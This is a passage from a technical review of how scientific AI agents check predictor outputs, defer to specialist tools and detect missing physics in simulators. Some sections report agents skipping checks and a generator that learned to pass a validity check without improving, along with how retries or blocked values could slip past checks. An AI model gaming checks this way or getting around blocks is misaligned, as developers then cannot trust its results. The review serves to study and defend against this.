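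Distance checks have fewer exceptions and can block outputs. *FamilySpace* (2026), for example, requires atoms to be at least 0.5 Å apart and the unit cell to have a volume of at least 0.1 Å³. These limits catch only absurd structures, since the two atoms in a hydrogen molecule, among the closest in chemistry, are 0.74 Å apart, and one atom in a typical solid takes up more than 100 times the minimum volume. The check also runs after another program has relaxed the structure, so its result is weak evidence about the generator's raw output.

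Crystallographers check measured structures with a more detailed tool, checkCIF, a service of the International Union of Crystallography. It reads the standard file format for crystal structures and tests whether the file is complete, whether its cell, formula and density agree, and whether the geometry and symmetry are plausible. It grades its alerts A, B, C or G, where A marks a probable serious problem and G gives general information. Authors who submit a paper with a serious alert normally have to correct the structure or explain the alert in writing. This is a good model for rules with exceptions, because an unusual but real structure can be accepted if someone gives a reason.

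### The imaginary-frequency test

Quantum-chemistry programs find a molecule's stable shape by geometry optimisation, which moves the atoms until the forces on them are close to zero. The forces vanish at the bottom of an energy valley, where the shape is stable, but also at the top of a pass between two valleys, so the optimiser can stop at either.

A frequency calculation tells them apart. It measures how the energy curves when the atoms move along each of the molecule's vibrations. For a vibration with stiffness $k$ and effective mass $\mu$, the frequency is

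$$\nu = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{\mu}}$$

In a valley, every $k$ is positive. At the top of a pass, the energy falls along one direction, so one $k$ is negative and its frequency is an imaginary number. A stable shape should have no imaginary frequencies, and a transition state should have exactly one. As with negative reaction barriers, the rule works only if the checker's input specifies which of the two the agent was looking for.

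If a structure has an unexpected imaginary frequency, the software should move the atoms along that vibration and optimise again. Very small imaginary frequencies are often numerical noise, which tighter settings remove. Until the structure passes, the checker should block any free energy calculated from it, because the standard formulas assume a stable shape.

Agents can skip this test. Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Gráfico*, gave GPT-5 a code tool and web search for two chemistry exercises. In the first, GPT-5 skipped the frequency calculation and built chlorine trifluoride as a flat triangle, although the real molecule is T-shaped. Forces can cancel in such a symmetrical shape, so a frequency calculation might have exposed the mistake.

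In the second exercise, predicting an acid's strength, GPT-5 did calculate the frequencies, because it needed them for the free energies. But it didn't check whether any were imaginary, which would have required only a rule applied to the existing output. Its final pKa of −5.0 was below the accepted range of −2.70 to 1.50, though Bai and colleagues attribute this to how it treated the solvent. Each exercise was run only once, so the results don't show how often agents omit this check.

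The El Agente Gráfico system divides the work into steps with fixed connections. After each step, a small language model chooses the next one from a permitted list, and code checks the inputs before that step runs. In a study of a dye, one structure had an imaginary frequency, so the system removed the frequency and optimised the structure again before calculating how the dye absorbs light.

However, the published code for the optimisation step also lets the small model go straight to the absorption calculation or stop. The instruction to calculate frequencies first is only in the step's description, which the model can disregard. A developer who wants to guarantee the frequency test should remove those two options.

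### How many flags are real

Suppose a predictor gives 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. A checker that catches 60% of the wrong outputs and falsely flags 1% of the good ones would flag 120 wrong outputs, miss 80, and flag 98 good ones. Of the 218 flagged outputs, about 55% would actually be wrong.

In general, if $p$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $s$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of good ones that it falsely flags, then

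$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

The same checker performs very differently with better and worse predictors:

| Wrong outputs | Flags | Flags that are real | Wrong outputs that pass | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 112 | 11% | 8 | 0.08% |
| 2% | 218 | 55% | 80 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1,280 | 94% | 800 | 9% |

About nine in ten flags are false for the best of these predictors, so an agent or a chemist may learn to ignore them. Nearly every flag correctly marks an error when the checks run on the worst predictor, but one in eleven of the outputs that pass the checks is still wrong.

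The false-flag rate matters just as much. If SMACT wrongly rejected 17% of good crystals, as the database result suggests it might, then at a 2% error rate it would raise 1,786 flags, and only 7% would mark actual errors. False flags also accumulate when an output has to pass many tests. If each of 18 independent tests rejected 1% of good outputs, together they would reject 17%. Real tests overlap, so the total would be lower, but this accumulation is still a good reason for PoseBusters to have loose thresholds.

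Rechecking the 218 flagged outputs with a second method would clear most of the false flags, but it wouldn't find any of the 80 wrong outputs that passed. To find any of those, the developer has to check a sample of the passing outputs. A random sample of 500 would contain about four wrong ones, enough to show that errors are getting through but too few to measure the error rate well.

### Valid structures that are wrong

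A physically possible ligand pose may still be in the wrong part of the protein. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues point out that a program can check whether a pose is physically possible from atom sizes and the ligand's bonds, but checking its accuracy requires an experimental structure, which doesn't exist for a new prediction.

Repeating the prediction gives some evidence of whether it is correct. Broster and colleagues compared the 25 poses in each set and found that the average distance between them was 0.30 Å when all were correct and 3.11 Å when all were wrong. To score agreement, they cap each pose's distances to its three nearest neighbours at 2 Å, divide them by 2 Å, and subtract the average from 1. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the poses agree closely.

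When one set's chosen pose was correct and another's was wrong, this score ranked the correct set higher 86.6% of the time, compared with 75.7% for a standard confidence score from the models. A low score is a good reason to run a second calculation with a different method, but a high score is weaker evidence that the pose is correct, since a model can repeat the same wrong pose 25 times.

Bai and colleagues found a different kind of valid but wrong structure in a study of porous crystals. Agents built programs that compared surface areas reported in research papers with values calculated from crystal files. Some files contained the crystal from another paper. Such a file is well formed and yields an ordinary surface area, so it passes every check on format and geometry. During development, El Agente Gráfico had detected one such mismatch and added a rule that the file must match the paper.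 On three papers held back for testing, the rule stopped another mismatch, which a program written by Claude Code missed. This is one case, but the rule is easy to add and applies to any pipeline that fetches files by name.

### Real values that break the rules

Rules can also reject good outputs when their assumptions fail. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* shows accurate poses that PoseBusters rejected because the ligand was bound to a metal ion. Atoms that bind to an ion sit much closer to it than unbonded atoms would, so the tests count the bond as a clash. Even the rule that absolute temperature cannot be negative has an exception, because physicists assign negative values to some systems of magnetic spins.

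Stating a rule's assumption in the rule itself helps developers notice when it may not apply. For example, a developer who reads "unbonded atoms must not overlap" is more likely to ask whether the atoms are bonded than one who reads "distance above 2.55 Å". If the assumption doesn't hold for a particular call, the checker should skip the rule and record that it did. No rule can determine by itself whether a flagged value is a discovery.

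### Predictors that have learned to pass

Developers increasingly build the rules into the predictor. Co-folding models start from random atom positions and remove the noise step by step. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues add a correction to the last 40 of 200 steps, which pushes overlapping atoms apart and restores the ligand's bond lengths, angles and flat rings. The correction moves no atom more than 0.45 Å at a time. The model undoes about 92% of each correction in its next step, but the remainder builds up. In a test on four difficult targets, the overlap in the model's own predictions fell by 80% over those steps with the correction and rose by 12% without it.

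They report that this made every structure valid on five benchmarks, with both Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, and left accuracy about the same. The Gauss-Seidel method also has a reported validity of 100%, but it requires further model training. Steering a model toward valid structures without enforcing the rules still allowed some failures.

These corrections are improvements, because later calculations need sound geometry, but they also remove a warning. If every output passes a test, passing doesn't make an output more likely to be correct. Before the correction, a distorted ligand might have been a sign that the model was performing poorly on an unfamiliar protein.

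When Mastej and colleagues trained a crystal generator with SMACT's pass-or-fail result as the reward, it got better at passing the check but not at making good crystals. The average reward rose from 0.834 to 0.940, but the share of crystals stable enough to be plausible barely changed, from 32.8% to 33.0%. The share that were also unique and new fell from 7.6% to 7.0%.

A graded reward for common oxidation states raised the share of plausibly stable crystals to 43.1%, although fewer of them were new. So a check can be a useful training signal, but the developer then needs to judge the results with a check that the generator hasn't trained on.

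An agent can have the same effect without any training if it may call the predictor again after each block. Suppose the predictor is always wrong about a certain molecule, and each wrong output independently has a 40% chance of passing, as in the example above. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

The checker should therefore limit retries and report how many attempts came before a pass.

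### Blocking and advisory verdicts

If a check only flags an output, the agent still decides whether to use it. Reliability labels had little effect on the agents in Yang and colleagues' search test. A specific message, such as "bond length 40% above the limit", may work better than a general label, but an agent can still ignore it.

Some current systems use checks only as advice. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a drug-discovery agent receives a list of the PoseBusters tests that a molecule passed or failed. The proportion passed can also count toward the score that the system tries to maximise when it designs molecules, so the same check can be used both to guide the design and to evaluate the result. The system runs PoseBusters on the ligand without the protein, so passing every test doesn't rule out a clash between the two.

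Blocking is stronger only if the agent can't get around it. The checker has to remove the value from the text the agent receives, because an agent that reads "rejected: yield 130%" can still use the 130%. The checker should keep the original value in a log for developers. It should also run again on the final answer, since the agent may calculate a new value from valid tool outputs or supply one from memory.

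The agent also needs a way to proceed after a check blocks a value. Agents often fail to recover even from faults that produce explicit errors, so the error message should identify the broken rule and offer an alternative, such as another predictor or permission to report that no reliable value exists. For rules with exceptions, the developer can let a person release the value and record the reason. When El Agente Gráfico's rule stopped the mismatched crystal files, the user asked for an explanation and then approved a repair, after which the calculation could continue.

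## Deciding when to defer to a specialist predictor

A tool can return a value that passes every validity check but differs from what the agent's model predicted. Physical rules cannot settle the conflict because both values are possible, so the agent, or the software around it, has to decide how much to rely on each source.

### Choosing between two answers

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether a compound is soluble enough to test. When the tool disagrees with the agent's own answer, the agent should follow whichever is more likely to be right, given that disagreement and what it knows about the compound.

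The two mistakes may not cost the same. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the tool is right in a conflict of this kind, and $p_M$ the probability that the model is. Let $C_A$ be the cost of a wrongful acceptance and $C_R$ the cost of a wrongful rejection. The agent should follow the tool when

$$p_T\, C_R > p_M\, C_A$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester has measured 1,000 compounds and compared the results with both sources:

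| Compounds | Both right | Only the tool right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 inside the tool's validity domain | 690 | 170 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 outside it | 35 | 10 | 30 | 25 |

The tool is right on 90.5% of the 1,000 compounds and the model on 77.5%, so an agent that always follows the tool gets 905 right. But when the two disagree on a compound outside the tool's validity domain, the tool is right in only 10 of 40 cases and the model is right in the other 30. An agent that follows the tool inside the domain and its own model outside it gets 925 right.

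Overall accuracy is even more misleading when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If wrongly accepting the tool's answer is four times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the tool has to be right in more than 80% of conflicts to be worth following. It is right in only 180 of the 230 conflicts, or 78%. Its overall accuracy of 90.5% is above the threshold, but that figure includes all the compounds on which the sources agree. The agent shouldn't rely on the 78% figure either, because it combines compounds inside and outside the tool's domain. The tool is right in 89% of the conflicts inside its domain, where the agent should follow it, and 25% of those outside, where it should not.

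When a question has many possible answers, the agent's memory and its tool may both be wrong. Cheng and colleagues found this in about 30% of the conflicts they recorded between GPT-4o's memory and its tools. In such cases the agent needs a third option, such as using a second tool, taking a measurement or admitting that it doesn't know.

### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers study this choice under the name "learning to defer". Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, considered a model that can either answer or pass the case to a decision-maker, such as a doctor. Earlier methods charged the model a fixed penalty for each pass, which taught it to pass whenever it was unsure. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the loss from the decision-maker's own answer. Let $K$ be the set of cases that the model keeps and $D$ the set that it passes on. Training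 then minimises

$$\sum_{i \in K} L(y_i, m_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \in D} L(y_i, d_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true answer to case $i$, $m_i$ is the model's answer, $d_i$ is the decision-maker's answer, and $L$ is the loss for a wrong or uncertain answer.

The paper's example is a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty for deferring, the model would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low.

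Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. If $Y$ is the true answer and $M$ the expert's answer, the model should defer on input $x$ when

$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M=Y \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert, which could be a specialist predictor, is right on inputs like this one. If consulting the expert takes time or money, the builder can add a fixed penalty for deferring. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the total penalty for deferring as $\alpha + \beta$ if the expert is wrong and $\beta$ if it is right, where $\beta$ is the fixed part.

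To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers. Let $q_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the true answer and $q_\perp$ the probability that it gives to deferring. The loss on one example is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[M=Y]\,\log q_\perp$$

The second term applies only when the expert is right, so the network learns to defer on the kinds of input the expert handles well.

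When a model is simple, training it together with the deferral rule can work better than training it separately from an estimate of the expert's accuracy and then comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on one of them, and the model can only draw a straight line between classes. Trained alone on both groups, the model fits neither. If it is trained with the deferral rule, the expert handles the group it is perfect on, and the model fits the other group well.

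The builder of an agent usually can't retrain the language model for each tool, but can still use past cases to learn when to defer. Each case records the input, the tool's answer, the model's answer and the truth. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites extensions of this method to numerical predictions, to several experts and to training in two stages.

These rules also require deciding whether to defer before seeing the expert's answer. That makes sense if the expert is a busy doctor. If a predictor runs in a second, the agent can call it every time and needs a deferral rule only when the predictor's answer differs from its own.

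### Combining two numerical estimates

When the answers are numbers, the agent can combine them instead of choosing one. Suppose the solubility predictor returns a log solubility of −6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which describes the typical size of its errors. The model's own estimate is −4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Inverse-variance weighting divides each estimate by the square of its standard deviation:

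$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_T/\sigma_T^2 + x_M/\sigma_M^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_M^2} = \frac{-6.2/0.36 \;-\; 4.0/2.25}{1/0.36 + 1/2.25} \approx -5.9$$

The tool receives 86% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.56.

Suppose the compound is outside the tool's validity domain, and tests on similar compounds put the tool's real standard deviation at 2.0. The tool's share of the weight falls to 36%, and the same formula gives about −4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The tool might still report a standard deviation of 0.6, so the software has to replace it with 2.0.

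The change could reverse a decision. If an experiment needs at least 10 micromoles per litre, the log solubility has to be −5 or higher. Assuming normally distributed errors, the chance of that is 5% under the first estimate and 57% under the second. The agent can reasonably drop the compound based on the first estimate, but under the second the odds are close to even, so someone should measure the solubility.

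The formula assumes that neither source is biased and that their errors are independent. The second assumption fails if the model and the predictor learned from the same published measurements, or if both know only drug-like molecules and go wrong in the same direction on anything else. It also fails if the model reads the tool's value before it makes its own estimate. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the best weight for the tool is

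$$w_T = \frac{\sigma_M^2 - \rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_M}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_M^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_M}$$

With the original standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.5, a correlation of only 0.4 brings this weight to exactly 1, so the model's estimate adds nothing and the agent should report the tool's value. If the agent kept using the simple formula, its typical error would be about 0.63, slightly worse than the tool's 0.6, although the formula would predict 0.56.

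The size of the disagreement is itself a useful check. If both standard deviations are honest and the errors are independent, the gap between the estimates should typically be about

$$\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_M^2} = \sqrt{0.36 + 2.25} \approx 1.6$$

The actual gap of 2.2 is 1.4 times this, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. A gap of 5 would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that one of the sources is broken or far too confident.

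Weighted averaging suits ordinary scatter, but it is a poor response to a broken tool. If an update switches the predictor from moles to millimoles per litre, every value shifts by 3 log units, and averaging only reduces the error. When a fault is the likely explanation, the agent has to choose one source or find another.

### An agent that copied its predictor

To apply either rule, an agent must know how reliable each source is on a particular kind of input. Wang and Vemuri tested whether an agent would make that judgement unprompted. Their tool was a graph neural network with fixed weights that sorted papers into 40 categories. This type of model classifies an item using the items linked to it, in this case by citations.

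The agent could make up to six tool calls per paper. One type of call returned a category with a confidence score. Another returned an anomaly score, and the agent could read in the tool's description that a high score meant the network was more likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, Qwen2.5-7B made only one call, for the category, and did not check the anomaly score.

The researchers ran the experiment five times, with 150 papers each time, and grouped the papers by how many of their neighbours shared their true category. They also tested the agent with no tool and with a different tool that listed the known categories of up to ten neighbouring papers. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column counts a paper as correct if the agent was right in at least one of its three set-ups.

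| Neighbours in the same category | Network alone | Agent with the network | Agent with neighbours' categories | Agent without a tool | Best choice for each paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30 | 29 | 13 | 16 | 41 |
| 30% to 70% | 44 | 44 | 40 | 20 | 62 |
| 70% or more | 71 | 71 | 81 | 42 | 93 |

The agent agreed with its tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, so it essentially repeated the tool's answers more slowly. In the first group, the tool was wrong on 70% of papers, but the agent did even worse on its own.

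Wang and Vemuri call the gap between the agent with the network and the best choice for each paper the "cost of deference", but this gap overstates what the agent could have gained. The best choice is made in hindsight, and one of three attempts at a paper may be right by luck. The agent with the network also didn't have the tool that listed neighbours' categories, so it couldn't have used that tool where doing so would have worked better. It did have the anomaly score, but ignored it.

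### A gate that helped in one group

If an agent doesn't choose between sources, a separate program might be able to choose for it. Wang and Vemuri built a gate that checked the categories of a paper's labelled neighbours. If more than 40% of the neighbours shared one category, the gate used the answer based on their categories. Otherwise, it used the network's answer.

In the group where at least 70% of neighbours shared the paper's category, the gate raised accuracy from 71% to 83%, about half of the possible gain. It lowered accuracy from 44% to 41% in the middle group and from 29% to 18% in the lowest. Overall accuracy was 47.5% with the gate, compared with 48.1% when always using the network. The first run had suggested a gain of 7 points, but this disappeared over five runs.

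The gate failed because it couldn't determine which group a paper belonged to. The true groups depend on the paper's own category, which the system is trying to predict. A paper whose neighbours mostly share a category may still belong to a different category from all of them.

A more flexible program did little better, reaching 49.6%. It learned from four clues: agreement among the neighbours, the network's confidence, the number of links, and disagreement with the neighbours. To estimate how much any program could gain from these clues, the researchers found similar papers in the other runs and used whichever source had worked best on them. The better of two such methods reached 53.7%, while choosing the best source for each paper would have given 65.6%. By this estimate, the four clues recovered at most about a third of the possible gain. This limit applies to those clues and to 750 papers,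 and a better clue could raise it.

In the experiment on a second collection, of Wikipedia articles about computer science, the agent again copied the network in 96% to 100% of cases. The neighbours' categories beat the network in the group with the fewest matching neighbours (38% against 25%), whereas in the first collection they did so in the group with the most. A gate tuned on one collection could therefore send articles in the other to the worse source.

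### Whether stronger models defer more

Wang and Vemuri also claim that stronger models defer more. Across the three groups, agreement with the network averaged 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 97% for the 3-billion version and 98% for the 7-billion version. Nearly all of the rise is between the 1.5-billion and 3-billion versions. The 1.5-billion version was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network, so its disagreements weren't good judgement.

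The result may also depend on the model family. With English prompts, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the network 98% of the time, but Mistral-7B agreed only 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%. Mistral-7B got 32% of the papers right and OLMo-2-7B got 36%, while the network got 49%, so both models would have done better by copying it.

Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their larger models generally adopted corrupted results less, though not with every tool. But they planted errors, so resistance was always correct, whereas Wang and Vemuri left the tool alone, and it was usually the better source. If larger models judge tools better, they could show both trends, agreeing more with correct outputs and less with corrupted ones. The smallest models may also disagree with a tool because they can't use it properly. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to give models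 of several sizes the same predictor, with both correct and corrupted outputs.

There are other reasons for caution about the graph-network results. The main experiments used only Qwen2.5 models, none larger than 7 billion parameters and all well behind current agents. The prompt also told the agent to consult tools, which may have encouraged it to accept what they returned. Both authors work for the company raptorX.ai, and an independent repeat with stronger models would be valuable. Still, the study shows that builders can't assume an agent will apply its own judgement to a tool's output. They can check this easily by comparing the agent's answers with the tool's raw output.

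### What models know about their own errors

Weighing a model's own estimate against a tool's requires a measure of how far off the model's estimate might be. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to predict molecular properties and give a standard deviation for each prediction. The models had no tools, but their prompts included 30 to 1,000 example molecules. The researchers also trained eight conventional predictors on the same examples.

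On three datasets that the language models hadn't memorized, larger stated uncertainties went with larger errors, but only weakly. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relation, was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. The models' stated uncertainty therefore contains some information, about as much as the conventional predictors' own uncertainty estimates, but it will often be small for a bad prediction.

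Inverse-variance weighting also needs the stated uncertainties to be the right size. Busch and colleagues did not assess this in general, but they give one relevant comparison, from a well-known solubility dataset that six of the seven models had partly memorized. Claude Sonnet 5.5's typical error was 0.42 times its stated standard deviation on molecules whose published value at least one model could recall, and 1.27 times on the rest. Its stated uncertainty was therefore too large for the first group and too small for the second. If the factor of 1.27 applied to the earlier example, the model's standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to 1.9, and the combined estimate for the compound outside the tool's domain would move from −4.8 to −5.0.

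A specialist predictor isn't always more accurate than the agent. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted how compounds divide between oil and water with a typical error of 0.60, compared with 1.17 for TabPFN, a strong general-purpose predictor for tables of data. TabPFN improved faster as the number of examples grew. An agent should therefore be less willing to defer to a predictor trained on a few dozen compounds than to one trained on thousands.

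A model's stated trust in a source may not predict which source it will rely on. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the human higher. For six tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each source, with the real outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one source. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human and the algorithm were the more accurate source equally often. The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six tasks, and did so in about 70% of cases on two of them.

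When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, much of this pattern had disappeared. The newer models usually bet on the better source, with only a slight, statistically borderline preference for algorithms, though their ratings had shifted toward algorithms. Because the models chose between a human and an algorithm, rather than between a tool and their own belief, the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents defer to tools. But it suggests that current models can use a track record when they have one. Where a bare reliability label had little effect, a builder could instead put the tool's past results on similar inputs in the prompt.

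### A confidence threshold for lung nodules

A builder can also measure how a model's stated confidence relates to its errors and correct for the difference. Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, did this for nodules, small growths in the lung that may be cancerous. A language model read a short description of each nodule's size, position, edges and texture, and stated its confidence $c$ that the nodule was malignant. The software converted this into a corrected probability:

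$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(A \log\frac{c}{1-c} + B\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the researchers fitted $A$ and $B$ on separate cases with known labels. If $\hat{p}$ was at least 0.78 or at most 0.22, the system used the language model's answer. Otherwise it sent the case to a specialist network trained on the scans themselves.

With these limits, the language model decided 76.5% of the 955 nodules and the specialist decided the rest. Without the correction, the language model would have kept only 65.5%. The best language model alone was right on 83.0% of nodules, the specialist alone on 85.1%, and the combination on 86.9%. The correction also reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.085 to 0.042.

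The gain over the specialist is small, about 17 nodules, and probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using predictions for the same nodules on which they reported the results. The specialist alone was slightly more likely to rank a malignant nodule above a benign one (0.933 against 0.920), which is the other common measure they used.

The nodules were also a favourable test. Islam and colleagues left out the nodules that radiologists had rated ambiguous, which are the cases where the decision to defer matters most. The labels were radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results. Radiologists had also judged each nodule's edges and texture, so the language model had expert input on every case, including those it nominally decided alone.

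ConfTriage uses the kind of rule that Madras and colleagues set out to replace, because it depends only on the language model's confidence. If the specialist were worse than the language model at some type of nodule, the system would still send it the uncertain cases of that type. The specialist also never runs on the other 76.5% of cases, so it can't catch the language model's confident errors. Skipping those cases saves computing time, but if a predictor needs very little computing time, a builder could run it on every case and examine the disagreements.

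### Making the choice in code

For an agent with a specialist predictor, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Have the model write down its own estimate, with an uncertainty, before it receives the tool's value.
2. Run the validity checks, and find out whether the input is inside the tool's validity domain. If it isn't, use the tool's measured error on such inputs.
3. If the two values agree within their expected error, use the tool's value. Agreement is weaker evidence if both sources learned from the same data.
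4. If they disagree, use the record of past conflicts on similar inputs and the cost of each mistake to choose an answer. For numbers with independent errors and no sign of a fault, combine the estimates.
5. If there is no such record, or the decision could go either way, get a measurement, an independent calculation or a human opinion. If none is available, report both values and the conflict.

The language model must supply the estimate in step 1, but ordinary code can do the rest. Code applies the same rule on every call, and a tester can run it on old cases before it is used. An agent, by contrast, may skip the warning score, as Qwen2.5-7B did, or work out the right value but still report the tool's wrong one, as in the code-executor tests.

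*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for taking a related decision away from the agent. The paper's software decides when an agent should ask for help, which may come from a tool, a person or further information. It estimates the chance that help would improve the answer and calls for help when that chance exceeds a threshold. The software adjusts the threshold so that the agent goes without help in at most a chosen share of the cases where help would have improved the answer.

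One study tested three older models on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and questions about tables. It compared letting the agent decide when to ask for help with leaving that decision to software that learned from the text of each task. When both missed the same share of opportunities to ask, the software asked for help less often in all 12 combinations of task and model. Using a threshold on the model's own confidence was unreliable, and sometimes led to far more requests for help than the agent made.

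However, Kiyani and colleagues address when to call a tool rather than when to believe it. On the three tasks with a checkable answer, they count help as valuable if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but they treat help that turns a right answer into a wrong one the same as help that changes nothing. This is reasonable for a reliable tool, but a builder who expects tools to fail without warning would also have to count the right answers that become wrong.

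Moving the decision into a fixed program makes it consistent, but the main objection is that the program may have no more information than the agent. Wang and Vemuri's gates ran outside the agent and still couldn't reliably detect the network's errors from the four clues. In their experiment, a program that always used the network would have done about as well as the gates. Always using the tool is a sensible default when it is the better source and nobody has found a clue that identifies its errors.

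A builder can collect better information over time, but only by checking cases that the rule would normally leave alone. A system that asks for a measurement only when the sources disagree never discovers the errors they share. Kiyani and colleagues deal with a similar gap by asking for help in a small random share of the cases below the threshold, and giving those cases extra weight when they adjust the threshold. When a person does the checking, the random cases compete with urgent ones for that person's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for a system in which only an expert's review reveals whether the language model was right, and each case sent for review lengthens the queue for the others.

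## Recognising that a simulator is missing physics

Scientists often estimate a sample's material properties by adjusting them in a simulator until its output matches measurements of the sample. If the simulator leaves out something that happens in the real sample, the fitted properties can shift away from their true values to compensate. No error message appears, the curves match well and every fitted value is physically possible, so the values pass validity checks. The agent may also have no other estimate to compare them with, because it is measuring the sample for the first time.

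*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests how agents cope with a simulator that is missing physics. The benchmark uses the standard laboratory problem of measuring how a material conducts and stores heat.

### A heated plate and an incomplete simulator

The sample is a flat plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front face, and the rear face loses heat to the air. The agent has to find three properties. The conductivity $k$ describes how well the material carries heat, the heat capacity $\rho c$ is the heat needed to warm a given volume by one degree, and the coefficient $h$ describes how quickly heat escapes from the rear face. A run goes as follows:

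1. The agent receives the data from one heating experiment and a one-dimensional simulator, which treats the plate as a single piece with heat flowing only from front to back.
2. It can design up to four more experiments by choosing the heater's power and timing, the duration and the positions of the thermometers.
3. It runs the simulator and fits it to the data within a computing budget. A finer grid uses more of the budget.
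4. It submits an estimate and a 95% interval for each property. It also predicts a measurement at three times the permitted power and duration, which it can't run.

The "real" plate is itself a simulation, with a grid four times finer in space and time and, in many tasks, extra physics. The researchers therefore know the true properties exactly. They don't tell the agent which of these situations it is in:

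| Situation | What is wrong | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing physics | The plate has a glued joint, radiates from its front face, loses heat through its sides, or has a conductivity that changes with temperature | Reports intervals that contain the true properties anyway |
| Coarse solver | The simulator's default grid or time step is too large | Refines it before blaming the physics |
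| Both | The solver is coarse and physics is missing | Fixes the solver, then still deals with the physics |
| Weak data | The first experiment can't determine all three properties | Runs a better experiment or reports wide intervals |
| Several simulators | One of those offered is right, or none is | Picks the right one, or recognises that none fits |
| Control | Nothing | Trusts the simulator |

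About 30% of the tasks are controls, so an agent that always distrusts its simulator does badly.

### A near-perfect fit that is 12% low

In one task, the plate contains a glued joint that the simulator does not model. The simulator's best fit looks nearly perfect, but the fitted conductivity is 12% too low.

A plate in a steady state shows why. If the plate has thickness $L$ and the glue adds a thermal resistance $R$, the total resistance is $L/k + R$. The simulator has no glue, so it can match this total only by lowering the conductivity to $k_{\text{fit}}$:

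$$\frac{L}{k_{\text{fit}}} = \frac{L}{k} + R \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{k_{\text{fit}}}{k} = \frac{1}{1 + kR/L}$$

To cause a 12% shortfall, a joint must resist heat as much as an extra 14% of plate would. The benchmark's temperatures change over time, so its fits don't follow this formula exactly, but the error is in the same direction.

The clue that the simulator is missing physics is a pattern in the residuals, the differences between the measured and simulated temperatures. If the simulator were right, the residuals would be only thermometer noise, scattered randomly around zero. Here they form a pattern and reach about 1.25 °C, or 25 times the noise of 0.05 °C. A 1.25 °C difference is easy to overlook on a graph that spans tens of degrees.

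The agent can request three diagnostics. One tests for long runs of residuals with the same sign, another fits the early and late data separately, and the third compares experiments with different heating strengths. All three check for standard signs of a faulty model. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends allowing for model error when the residuals after fitting are smooth or correlated, and *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) warns that a faulty simulator may give incompatible property values for different parts of the data.

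A coarse solver can also produce patterned residuals, so the agent has to refine the grid and time step first. If the pattern remains, missing physics is the more likely cause.

A model can have random residuals and still get the physics wrong. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) had coding agents build models of mechanical and electrical devices from measurements. One model of a battery-driven motor had residuals 1.03 times the noise and passed tests on five experiments that the agent had not seen. But over 20 seconds, it turned 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy into 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The agent had separately fitted two constants that must be equal in a real motor, and other fitted values had shifted in ways that compensated for the difference. Checking the energy balance exposed the error, which further measurements of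 the same kind could not have done.

### Why more data can make things worse

O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates the general problem with an imaginary machine. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort, $y = \beta x$, and the true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

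Fitting the straight line to noisy data gives these estimates of $\beta$, with the standard deviation in brackets:

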